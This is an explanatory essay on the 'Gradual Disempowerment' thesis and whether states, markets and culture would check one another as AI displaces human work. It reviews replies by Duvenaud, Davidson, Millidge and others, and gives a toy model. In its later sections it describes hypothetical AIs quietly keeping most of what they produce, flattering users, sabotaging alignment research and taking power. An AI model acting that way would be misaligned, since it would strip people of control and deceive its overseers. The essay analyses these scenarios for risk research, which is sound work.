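# Do states, markets and culture check one another? An objection to "Gradual Disempowerment"

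## What does "Gradual Disempowerment" claim, and what is the objection to it?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical scenario in which humans lose control of their civilisation to artificial intelligence (AI) without any machine seizing power. Companies, governments and private people hand work and decisions to AI one task at a time, because the AI does them better or more cheaply, until humans have little say left in the economy, the state or culture. This requires no sudden event, unlike most scenarios of AI catastrophe, in which, for example, a system deceives its makers and then takes over, or a person uses AI to build a weapon.

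*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, is the fullest statement of the idea. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. The full paper appeared in January 2025. An eleven-page version with the same argument followed that July at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In October 2026 CBS News presented the scenario to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, describing it as possibly the hardest such scenario to stop.

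The argument has six steps:

1. Large societal systems, such as the economy and the state, shape what happens to everyone. At present they are fairly well aligned, which means that they mostly reward and produce what humans want. Nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the fact that the systems cannot run without people.
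3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what humans want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people have.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and at the extreme unable to feed and protect themselves. The authors count that as an existential catastrophe.

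"Alignment" usually describes an AI that does what its designers intend, but Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societal systems. Their argument does not require a disobedient AI, because the economy could stop serving people even if every AI followed its owner's instructions.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Explicit alignment is deliberate, as when voters throw out a government that let food prices double. Implicit alignment needs no such intention. A government that needs soldiers and factory workers has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and literate, even if it doesn't care about them. As Duvenaud told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". He also attributes the rise of liberal democracy to competition between nations that needed educated and willing citizens, with moral enlightenment playing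 little part. Historians could dispute that, but the argument requires only that being needed was one of the things that protected people, and that nobody has yet seen a large society in which people weren't needed.

### How the three systems drift

In the economy, people steer production mainly by earning wages and spending them. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A firm that keeps human staff out of loyalty loses business to one that replaces them with AI.

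Culture drifts in a different way. Until recently only people made songs, stories and creeds and passed them on, so a creed that ruined all its believers tended to die out. AI now writes, recommends content and keeps people company, and in the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud worried about ideas that spread from one AI to another whether or not they are good for humans.

A state depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and over time this has allowed them to demand rights and votes in return. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, much as a rentier state lives on oil, has little incentive to keep granting these. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could also give governments unprecedented influence over what their citizens think and do.

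How bad the result would be depends on whether the disempowerment is relative, meaning humans lose their share of influence but still live well, or absolute, meaning they lose even the means to protect and sustain themselves. Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and perhaps to last a long time, with people enjoying "luxury apartments" while a machine economy grows around them. The danger comes later, once that economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource, perhaps land or power, scarce again, and humans have to compete with machines for it. Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and concedes that humans might keep collecting a small rent forever.

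### Six channels between the systems

Section 5 of "Gradual Disempowerment" raises an objection: states, markets and culture might keep one another aligned through something like checks and balances. If so, showing that each could drift on its own would not show that all three would, because the other two would correct whichever one drifted.

The same section, "Mutual Reinforcement", discusses how the systems affect one another. Three systems have six possible channels of influence, one in each direction between each pair. There are historical examples of each channel acting as a check, though some examples are stronger than others.

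The most familiar influence runs from the state to the economy. In 1833 Parliament barred most British textile mills from employing children under nine. A mill owner who alone gave up child labour would have lost money to competitors, so the correction had to come from outside the market. Influence also runs from the economy to the state. Charles I of England ruled for eleven years without a parliament, but had to call one in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. Milton Friedman developed a general theory of this influence in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He argued that economic arrangements matter to political freedom because they affect whether power is concentrated or dispersed, and that competitive capitalism is necessary for that freedom but not sufficient.

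Culture has checked the state in Bangladesh. When protests spread there in July 2024, the government responded with force. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), repression in the final phase seemed to stop deterring protesters and to provoke more resistance instead. On 5 August, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned and fled. The state can also influence culture. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, outlawed segregation in restaurants and hotels when local custom in much of the South still demanded it.

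Culture and the economy also influence each other. In the 1790s many British households stopped buying sugar that slaves had grown, giving up some comfort for moral reasons. In the other direction, British and American employers who ran short of workers in the 1940s and 1950s dropped their rules against employing married women, and disapproval of working wives faded over the following decades. The employers acted because they needed labour, not to change the culture, so this is a case of implicit alignment. It would not recur if machines could fill the posts.

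### The objection at full strength

So far the objection requires only that the systems influence one another, and that influence can also be harmful. The objection is much stronger when it takes people into account. Drift in one system harms people who still take part in the other two. A worker who loses a job to AI can still vote, complain to the neighbours, join a movement or write to a newspaper. The worse the harm, the more people have a reason to push back. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, which runs the heating longer the further the room cools. On this view disempowerment ought to slow itself down, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues model only reinforcing feedback.

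*The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of large land acquisitions in Africa, traces something close to this sequence. The deals first weakened the traditional authorities who might have settled disputes locally. Media near the sites then ran more stories about land rights and corruption, on a yearly cycle. Elections came every four or five years, and at the next one, turnout in the affected communities rose, as did support for opposition parties. So a harm that began in the economy reached the state through culture. The study shows people turning to the other two systems, which is different from showing that anyone got land back, and the effect on the vote for incumbents was no longer clearly negative in the sample.

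In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one commenter made the same point by asking what would stop a candidate from winning on the slogan that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". This is a good question because anyone who believes that democracies would let their voters starve has to explain which part of winning votes stops working, and when. In their own summary, Kulveit and colleagues consider a milder version, whether humans would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", mainly because the pressure on each system spills over into the others.

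### What a working check needs

A check must meet four conditions to correct a system, and the British law of 1833 met all of them.

Someone has to notice the harm. In the mills, that took a parliamentary committee, which heard workers describe their childhoods and published their testimony. Slow losses are harder to see than injured children, and people may not recognize a harm that comes with cheaper goods and better services.

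Someone also needs a motive to act. The children had no votes, but adult mill hands wanted shorter hours for themselves, and evangelical reformers acted from conscience. James Madison, who helped to draft the American constitution, thought it unwise to rely on conscience. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote in *Federalist 51* in 1788, and he argued that an officeholder's own interest should be tied to the powers of the office. Checks outside government are also sturdier if the people who operate them gain something by doing so.

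Checking another system also requires the means to do it. An Act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills, but owners largely ignored it because there were no paid inspectors to enforce it. Parliament created some in 1833. Between societal systems, the means are usually votes, money, labour to withhold, or an audience. Duvenaud's timetable is a problem for the objection because people might still hold most of these means during a long and comfortable phase of relative disempowerment, but feel little urge to use them. By the time hardship gives them a motive, some of the means could be gone. The objection requires people to have both the motive and the means for long enough to get something done, and the timetable doesn't prove that they won't.

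Last, whoever does the checking needs enough independence from the system being checked. Many members of the Parliament of 1833 lived on rents from land and had no mills to protect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) forecasts that using one system to regulate another will fail because the correcting system will itself be captured. The paper has no measurements to support this claim about an imagined future, but it does identify where a check can fail while everything appears normal, with elections held on schedule and regulators still working. Complete independence is unrealistic, however, because a state that can tax and regulate companies has to deal with them, and they will lobby it.

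These checks are easy to confuse with the constitutional separation of powers, because both are called checks and balances. The separation of powers was designed to operate within the state, where it gives officials legal powers against each other, such as the veto and impeachment. Nobody designed the checks between the economy, the state and culture, and hardly any of them have a legal form. *Federalist 51* calls dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and treats the internal arrangements as auxiliary precautions. Madison's other safeguard is closer to the objection. He expected American society to be "broken into so many parts, interests, and classes of citizens" that a majority could not easily combine against a minority (Bill of Rights Institute, *Federalist No. 51*). A country could therefore keep its courts, legislature and executive in perfect balance and still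 lose the checks between the three systems if its government no longer depended on the people.

The dispute comes down to three questions. The first is whether the checks weaken as AI takes over from people. If they only weaken, drift in one system goes uncorrected, but the weakening alone does not spread it to the others. The second is whether the checks reverse, so that one system's influence on another starts to push it further from human interests. Drift would then spread through the channels that once carried corrections. The third is whether all humans lose power if the checks fail, or everyone except the few who own the machines or command the state. Someone can answer yes to the first two questions and still disagree with "Gradual Disempowerment" on the third, as the commenter on LessWrong does, who expects power to end up with "shareholders / dictators / corrupt politicians" before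 it ends up with AI.

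## Why do the authors think the checks would fail together?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that states, markets and culture influence one another. Section 5 of their paper gives three reasons to doubt that this influence would keep working in people's favour. First, influence between systems does not inherently favour human interests. Second, using one system to correct another puts extra strain on the one doing the correcting. Third, the incentive to replace humans with AI operates in all three systems. These reasons support different conclusions, and some need further arguments to support them.

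### Influence can run either way

The first reply is that the objection relies on systems influencing one another, but each system pushes the others towards whatever it rewards. A company can lobby for cleaner rivers or dirtier ones, so influence between two systems does not show that either will push the other towards human interests. If the economy has stopped serving people, its influence on the state may lead the state to stop serving them too.

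Duvenaud described a small case of this kind to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to retire an older chat model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5. Many users had formed intense relationships with the old model, and after their outcry the company restored it. Culture had changed how a company used its computers. Duvenaud concedes that nobody lost power, because the users wanted the model and got it. But he expects people's attachment to AI systems to grow until some people campaign to give AIs resources that other humans need, and such a campaign would influence companies in the same way.

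This reply describes how the links work, which shows that they could reverse but not how often they would do harm. In the historical cases, people took part in both of the linked systems as voters, workers or customers, which is probably why so many of the links helped correct problems. Kulveit and colleagues are suitably cautious in the abstract of the ICML version, writing that distortions in the three systems "may be mutually reinforcing".

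### What happens when the state pays everyone

People often respond to the worry that AI could push down wages by saying that the state will redistribute the gains. Kulveit and colleagues use this as their main example of a shifted burden, the extra strain on a system that people rely on to correct another.

Suppose AI takes over most paid work and wages fall. The state then taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This works economically, because people have money again and firms have a reason to make what people want.

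In this scenario, however, the government is like a rentier state: it depends less on its citizens' work for revenue, and they live on a payment it controls. A general strike today costs the treasury a great deal of revenue. In the scenario, few people have jobs to walk out of, and a government that suspended the payments could leave protesters unable to buy food. Human influence over the economy then depends almost entirely on human influence over the state, at a time when the state needs people less.

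Redistribution causes only part of this. Taxes on wages disappear because wages do, whether or not the state pays its citizens. Redistribution adds the government's leverage over them. The example is therefore a better argument against treating redistribution as sufficient than against redistribution itself, since without it people would be unnecessary and also poor. A government may also never use its leverage, or may find it hard to use if the constitution guarantees the payment.

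Citizens could own shares in the AI companies instead of receiving an allowance. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such protections were a great idea but more fragile than they seem. The owners would produce nothing and barely understand their firms, so they would depend on others to respect their property rights. He compared them to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. With share ownership, politicians would no longer decide a monthly payment, but the state would still have to enforce the owners' claims.

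The paper's shorter example is about culture. If AI-made stories, posts and companions spread ideas that harmed people, a government could police what AI systems produce. It would then have power over much of what its citizens read and hear, which would make it harder for them to expose its failings. How much harder depends on the rules, since requiring labels on AI-written articles gives officials far less control than requiring a licence for every model.

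Duvenaud expects governments to want the second kind of control. He doubts that any government would tolerate AI assistants that could help citizens organise effective opposition to it. Officials might keep models that obey every order for themselves and leave the public with "hobbled civilian versions". He also cites the 2025 American executive order against "woke AI" as a sign that politicians already think the values of AI models are worth fighting over.

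### One cause behind three failures

Both examples assume that the state can still make the correction, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A ministry that can process claims with AI has the same reason to cut clerks as an insurance company, and a film studio has a similar reason to cut writers. If the economy drifts because it relies less on humans, the state and culture are also coming to rely less on them, so neither is in a good position to correct the economy.

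This is a common-cause argument. Having three checks is reassuring only to the extent that they depend on different things. If each check had, say, a one in ten chance of failing, and they failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. If they could fail only from a shared cause that broke all three, they would fail together one time in ten.

Kulveit takes the argument further in a separate post about a year and a half of conversations on the subject. The post gives Kulveit's own views, which the co-authors had not agreed on, although some had noticed similar patterns. Kulveit compares the usual replies to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. When people hear that automation may strip them of economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute. If the state might stop needing its citizens, they say that democratic institutions and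 cultural values will constrain it. If culture might drift, they say there may be an economic or political solution.

Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But each answer assumes the rescuing system will stay as it is today, and whichever system comes last has to keep humans in power more or less unaided. Kulveit found this reasoning most often among people who study a single domain. Their theories describe one system well, but falling reliance on humans would undermine some of the assumptions behind them.

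The post is a good answer to anyone who responds to a problem in one system by assuming that another will solve it. It is a weaker answer to someone who has looked at all three and still thinks that one of them would keep working as a check. Kulveit was reporting conversations, and the critics' conclusion could still be true even if they argued for it badly.

The common-cause argument also has a gap. Falling reliance on humans directly removes implicit alignment, the kind that comes from being needed. It doesn't directly remove explicit alignment, since an unemployed person's vote still counts as much as a surgeon's. The two may also weaken at different speeds, because a bank can replace its call centre within a year, but a government can't replace its electorate that way. Showing that the checks would fail together requires explaining how people who lose their jobs would also lose the use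 of their votes.

### How losing work could cost people their political power

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud described several ways the checks could fail together. One is that people lose the means to disrupt anything. In 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement at the American border drove to the capital and honked their horns there for weeks. In future, Duvenaud said, "no one will have big trucks". Similarly, someone who attempts a coup today has to convince a great many soldiers, any of whom may refuse, but with an automated army the plotter may need only the administrator's password.

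Elections could also continue but fail as a check. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect human jobs and keep humans in charge, but thinks they will have no workable way to slow automation. He expects voters to elect them, watch the policy fail and look for a more sincere candidate next time. The LessWrong commenter asked what would stop a candidate from winning on behalf of starving voters. On Duvenaud's account, nothing would, but the candidate would then be unable to slow automation.

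Duvenaud predicts that citizens would lose their freedoms because they had become too good at politics. If people's only income is a state payment, they get richer by campaigning for a bigger payment to their own group. Duvenaud imagines 30% or 40% of the population doing this, with nothing else to do and AI to help them. He thinks a state could not survive that much agitation, so it would restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension in saying that people would lose power because they have so much of it, and Duvenaud accepted that description.

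If Duvenaud is right, the thermostat in the objection breaks. The harm does provoke people to push back, as the objection predicts, but the state responds by taking away their means of doing so. Redistribution begins as a correction to the economy and ends up making the state worse. This is a fairly detailed case of reversal, but it works only if every step holds. Pensioners are an awkward counterexample. Many of them live on state payments and have free time, yet politicians in rich democracies mostly court them. Duvenaud could reply that those politicians still govern countries that need the pensioners' children to work.

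Culture could also undermine voting. Duvenaud argued that as long as human votes matter, anything that would gain from getting around them is under pressure to change voters' minds or get machines the vote. Nobody has to plan this, because AI systems and movements that win over voters would gain resources and spread, while less persuasive ones would fade. The pressure would ease once human votes stopped mattering, since there would be little to gain from influencing them.

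Competition between countries underlies these routes. Duvenaud repeated the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account that Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating the old knights and poorly armed peasants. The Prussian elite disliked the idea but had to keep up. If rivalry once forced rulers to invest in ordinary people, it might later force them to stop. The theory is unsettled. At a workshop Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that an arms race between states takes money from welfare, and someone else then offered a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare in a stable equilibrium.

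Duvenaud made large concessions. He called AI that is truly loyal to its users the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn people early and help them tame their governments. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to make a prime minister abolish political freedoms, and Duvenaud agreed that leaders might see the danger and coordinate in time. He gave Norway as an example of a state that committed itself to sharing its oil wealth. But he was not confident, and pointed out that the heads of the leading AI companies had already failed to coordinate. They feared the same catastrophe, and each responded by starting a company to join the race.

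### Would the correcting systems be captured?

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo explains how such capture would come about (AGI means AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do). Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that compete for attention would worsen this habit in the economy, the state and culture. A regulator that ought to correct the economy would devote its staff and money to the latest outrage, lose the experts who understood the slower problem, and hand more of its decisions to AI.

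The paper's mathematics does not test this. It tracks a single quantity, the capacity of human institutions to contest an AI's recommendations. This capacity shrinks each year by up to 8% as institutions delegate decisions, and by another 9% if it goes unused. In the simulations, it passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. But the equation has no term that would let capacity grow, so it can only stay level or fall, and the lack of recovery is an assumption. The equation also does not represent the economy, state and culture separately, so it cannot show one capturing another.

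As historical evidence, Sahoo cites American federal spending on prevention, which the paper puts at $150 billion in 2007 and $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes this as a drop from about 86% of federal spending to about 52%, which cannot be right because the government spent more than $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even with correct percentages, a fall in one country's prevention budget would be weak evidence about whether culture or markets could correct a state.

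As a remedy, Sahoo recommends "system isolation firewalls", such as controls on the movement of capital, limits on political speech by companies, and cultural institutions with their own independent governance. These would stop misalignment from spreading between systems, but they could also block the corrections that the objection relies on.

### A small model of weakening and reversal

A simple model helps to separate checks that weaken from checks that reverse. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the misalignment of one system, which changes over time as follows:

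dx/dt = d − a·x + b·(the sum of x in the other two systems)

Here d is the pressure to drift, such as the savings from replacing staff with AI. The anchor, a, is the pull of human participation within the system, which grows stronger the further the system drifts. The third term, b, is the effect of the other two systems. If b is negative, the systems check one another. For example, trouble in the economy leads people to control the state more tightly. If b is positive, misalignment in one system adds to misalignment in the others.

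The resting point is where x stops changing, so dx/dt is zero. When the three systems are identical, the other two add up to 2x, which gives d − a·x + 2b·x = 0, or x = d/(a − 2b). With d set to 1, the resting points are:

| Effect of the other systems | Full anchor (a = 1) | Half anchor (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| They check (b = −0.2) | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| They have no effect (b = 0) | 1 | 2 |
| They reinforce (b = 0.2) | 1.67 | 10 |

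Halving a in all three systems represents the common cause. Misalignment then rises from 0.71 to 1.11 if the checks keep their full strength. That assumption is optimistic, because people operate the checks too. If the checks vanish as people lose influence, misalignment reaches 2.

For misalignment to rise from 2 to 10, b has to become positive. Each system's anchor of 0.5 is then only just stronger than the combined push of 0.4 from the other two. If a falls to 0.4, misalignment grows without limit. But the figure of 10 depends heavily on the choice of b, and would be 3.3 if b were 0.1 instead of 0.2.

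Checks can also fail to stop drift while they are still working. With b at −0.2, small differences between the systems start to grow once a falls below 0.2. If the economy drifts slightly further than the other systems, people tighten their control over the state and culture, which improve. With less trouble there, people have less reason to guard the economy, so it drifts further.

The firewalls that Sahoo recommends would set b to zero. With the half anchor, they would cut misalignment from 10 to 2 if the systems were reinforcing one another, but raise it from 1.11 to 2 if the systems still checked one another. Anyone who wants to build firewalls therefore needs to know whether b is positive or negative.

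Evidence that people matter less in each system would suggest that a had fallen, and probably that the checks had weakened, but not that b had become positive. That would require evidence that misalignment in one system was making another worse, as Duvenaud's story of redistribution and repression predicts.

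## Do the critics show that the checks would hold?

Few critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" deny that AI could make most people's work unnecessary. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about what would happen next. Some expect the public to fight back. Others expect the people who own companies and run governments to stay in control even if nobody else has a job. The difference matters because what keeps owners and presidents in control may not protect everyone else.

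### Would people resist?

Jedlička makes the fullest case for resistance, starting with how people interpret events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. With AI, a belief could instead prevent what people fear, because those who expect machines to take control may act early enough to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists.

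People also organise. Jedlička's examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's displaced workers may organise better, since many are skilled professionals. American screenwriters have already gone on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. But other people's livelihoods depend on AI, and Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs.

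People might resist AI or grow attached to it. Reactance theory, a psychological theory from the 1960s, predicts that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom will try to get it back, so an AI that monitors and nags its users could turn them against it. An AI that comforts its users could win them over. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't talk.

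Finally, countries differ, and early choices can last. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks, and later builders were bound by the result. The European Union, China and the United States are already making different choices about AI, so Jedlička doubts that the whole world would go the same way.

Jedlička's complaint that Kulveit and colleagues describe only reinforcing feedback is too strong. They themselves raise the objection about checks and describe several forces that correct a state, such as the threat of an uprising and the freedom of police officers to refuse orders, but they claim that AI would weaken these forces. They also propose new corrections, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. But they expect limits on AI's influence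 to be "mostly" stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. If so, people could interpret, organise and rebel just as Jedlička expects and still lose. But this describes a state that has already automated its police and army. Translators and programmers may lose their jobs years earlier, while the police are still human and have unemployed relatives. Kulveit and colleagues say little about those years, and Jedlička has the better argument about them.

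Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but few to think that people would win the resulting conflict. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The farm workers did somewhat better, since threshing machines were slow to return to some districts. His mechanisms don't show which of these outcomes to expect from AI, and he calls the results of such conflicts "indeterminate". He also concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any unrest broke out.

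Differences between countries are a similarly limited check. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries give up growth to keep humans in charge, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. A cautious country might manage well enough if it only had to stay prosperous, but it would be in more trouble if it also had to match its rivals' armies.

### Would owners keep their wealth?

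Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how people might use AI to stage coups, offers a defence that doesn't require the public to win anything. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, but the paper's authors have given it some of their most detailed replies.

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages. But if AIs receive no wages either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did receive wages, he expects competition to keep their pay low. Anyone with enough computers can run more copies of an AI, so its pay should fall towards the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. If that failed, governments could tax AI wages at more than 50%. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects economic power to become heavily concentrated, but among humans.

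One commenter objected that AIs might earn more than their running costs, reinvest the difference and become dominant, as some companies do despite competition. Davidson granted that AIs' wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to their running costs, but thought they might come close.

Kulveit raised a more serious objection, close to Duvenaud's doubts about citizens' shares, that people who live on capital income rely more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would rely on it any more than today, when it already protects everyone's property. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied, "If I lose my savings but can still work, I don't starve." But a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. This is a good answer for ordinary shareholders, who would have nothing to fall back on. It has less force against Davidson's main claim, because the biggest owners might well control the state that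 enforces their property rights.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that capital owners would keep their position even if their property rights were secure. Like Duvenaud, Millidge points to landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution and could have bought the factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best, in some countries without any violence.

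Millidge gives three reasons. First, the main form of capital changed from farmland, which gave steady returns, to factories, which were riskier but returned much more. Second, owners find it hard to spread their money across a fast-changing economy because most of the growth comes from new firms. Index funds today mainly track large, established companies, and founders who need little outside money can keep most of their firms. Third, investors can't take all the gains from something they don't understand. They would have to charge each person who needed their capital the most that person would pay, and nobody knows those amounts during an economic revolution.

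An owner can get richer and still lose influence. Suppose one group owns 90% of all capital and earns 5% a year, while another owns 10% and earns 12%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the first group is more than eleven times as rich, but its share of capital has fallen from 90% to about 26%.

Readers of Millidge's post disputed the history. One noted that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. One reader argued more convincingly that if AIs faithfully served their owners, it would be as if a fixed share of the industrialists and workers of 1800 had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocracy. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises a related argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return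 and shares of wealth stay as they are.

But equal advice wouldn't give people equal opportunities. The economist Philip Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a sovereign ruler can buy shares in private AI companies that aren't available through an ordinary retirement account. If the best returns stay in private companies, wealth would flow to the people who can already invest in them.

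Millidge is right that owning capital now is no guarantee of power later. But the aristocrats who lost power in the Industrial Revolution lost it to factory owners, who were also human. For machines to gain power in the same way, they would have to keep the gains themselves, either by owning property or by managing it for owners who no longer control them. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". Unless something like that happens, the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for power moving from one group of humans to another, which is close to what Davidson predicts.

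### Would consumers and leaders stay in control?

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AIs might produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what to pay for. People exploited through AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want, so producers don't just respond to demand. His example was anonymous accounts run by people with almost no economic power, which he thinks influence the opinions of the world's richest man. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AIs that made the culture. Kulveit answered that people already own clickbait businesses and run them to make money.

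Kulveit and his co-author have the stronger case here. Money lets people buy what they want but doesn't protect them from wanting something harmful, so human ownership of the economy wouldn't by itself keep culture from changing for the worse. Another commenter was more hopeful, pointing out that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, partly because few writers on their own side were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Groups with 1% of the money might then produce content about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose it if they preferred its message.

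Davidson is most confident about political leaders. He could not see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if AI did what they wanted. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. He compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each side gains by cheating, although both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Over many rounds, each can punish the other for cheating, which makes cooperation possible.

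Kulveit thinks people can keep an office after it has lost its power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the institution, with humans approving whatever the AIs propose. The alternative is that the AIs serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

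The example of the monarchy is weaker than it looks because, as one commenter objected, English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and the fate of Louis XVI in France gave later British monarchs a reason to cooperate. Mostly, other people took power from them by force or by threatening it. And if government AIs did serve one president, they would concentrate power as Davidson predicts.

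Another co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly give up power. A leader might accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleased. Rivals would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't hand power to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author replied that such an AI might be slower or less capable, so anyone who used it would be at a competitive disadvantage. Leaders also often ignore good advice and may fail to cooperate because there is no obvious way to split the gains.

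Davidson's defence therefore depends largely on how much performance a leader would give up by using a trustworthy AI. The defence is strong if the loss is small, because leaders would have every reason to protect themselves. If the loss is large, each leader would fear falling behind, and they might fail to coordinate even though there are few of them.

### How could everyone lose?

Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved technical alignment. But he guesses, without a calculation, that they are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

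It also depends on what "solved" means. Kulveit argued that people could still be disempowered if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He agreed that the danger would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a much higher standard. Davidson replied that even under the lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

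The LessWrong commenter who asked about starving voters and gold statues also argued that modern companies mostly serve their shareholders, even when those shareholders have little idea what the companies are doing, and asked why fully automated companies would stop. A co-author had already agreed with much of the criticism but could still picture serious disempowerment in a world where today's protections had not fully broken down. The co-author expected those protections to give way first over legal rights for AI. The commenter still asked for a single simple scenario, with each step plausible, that ended with AIs in charge and not a few rich or corrupt humans.

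Davidson's attempt to make the best case for the paper comes fairly close to providing one. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. The AIs do not try to seize power, but each uses some of the resources it controls for its own aims. People who rely on them anyway gain an advantage over people who don't, and to feel better about this, they come to believe that the AIs deserve those resources or that the distant future doesn't matter. They also prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies sell fewer truthful ones. Fewer people see the problem every year, and those who do must use the same AIs to protect their own wealth. Eventually the AIs take more than 99% of what they produce.

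In this story, competition in the economy changes culture, and the new culture stops voters and leaders from correcting the economy. Leaders fail to coordinate because there are hundreds of them, they distrust one another, and no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify that it is keeping its promises. Humans survive, and many live comfortably, but they lose almost all influence over the future. Davidson finds it harder to believe that people would ignore the danger if they were about to die.

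The story works only if AIs are good enough not to seize power but bad enough to keep most of the proceeds, and stay that way for years. Davidson doubts that this is stable, because people could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on fixing the AIs' tendency to keep the proceeds. If the researchers were fairly well aligned, they would help to fix it. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that the fault might get harder to fix as AIs became more capable and their tasks more complex.

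Davidson then tries to tell the story with alignment solved. In his story, companies could build truthful AI but don't sell it because it makes them look bad, and they end up deceiving themselves too. A few people still seek the truth, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose every vote. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still considers it a small risk, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and the companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want honest answers.

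These scenarios answer the claim that total disempowerment makes no sense, but they don't show that it is likely. Davidson's question about the direction of the feedback also remains open. When a co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, Davidson replied that he could not see why three systems that start out good wouldn't reinforce one another and stay good. The co-author thought it could "easily go the opposite way".

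### Were the checks strong to begin with?

An opposite criticism is that the checks may already have been weak before AI, in which case Kulveit and colleagues overrate them. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. It may also be getting harder for people to notice a problem. The National Center for Education Statistics reports that the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

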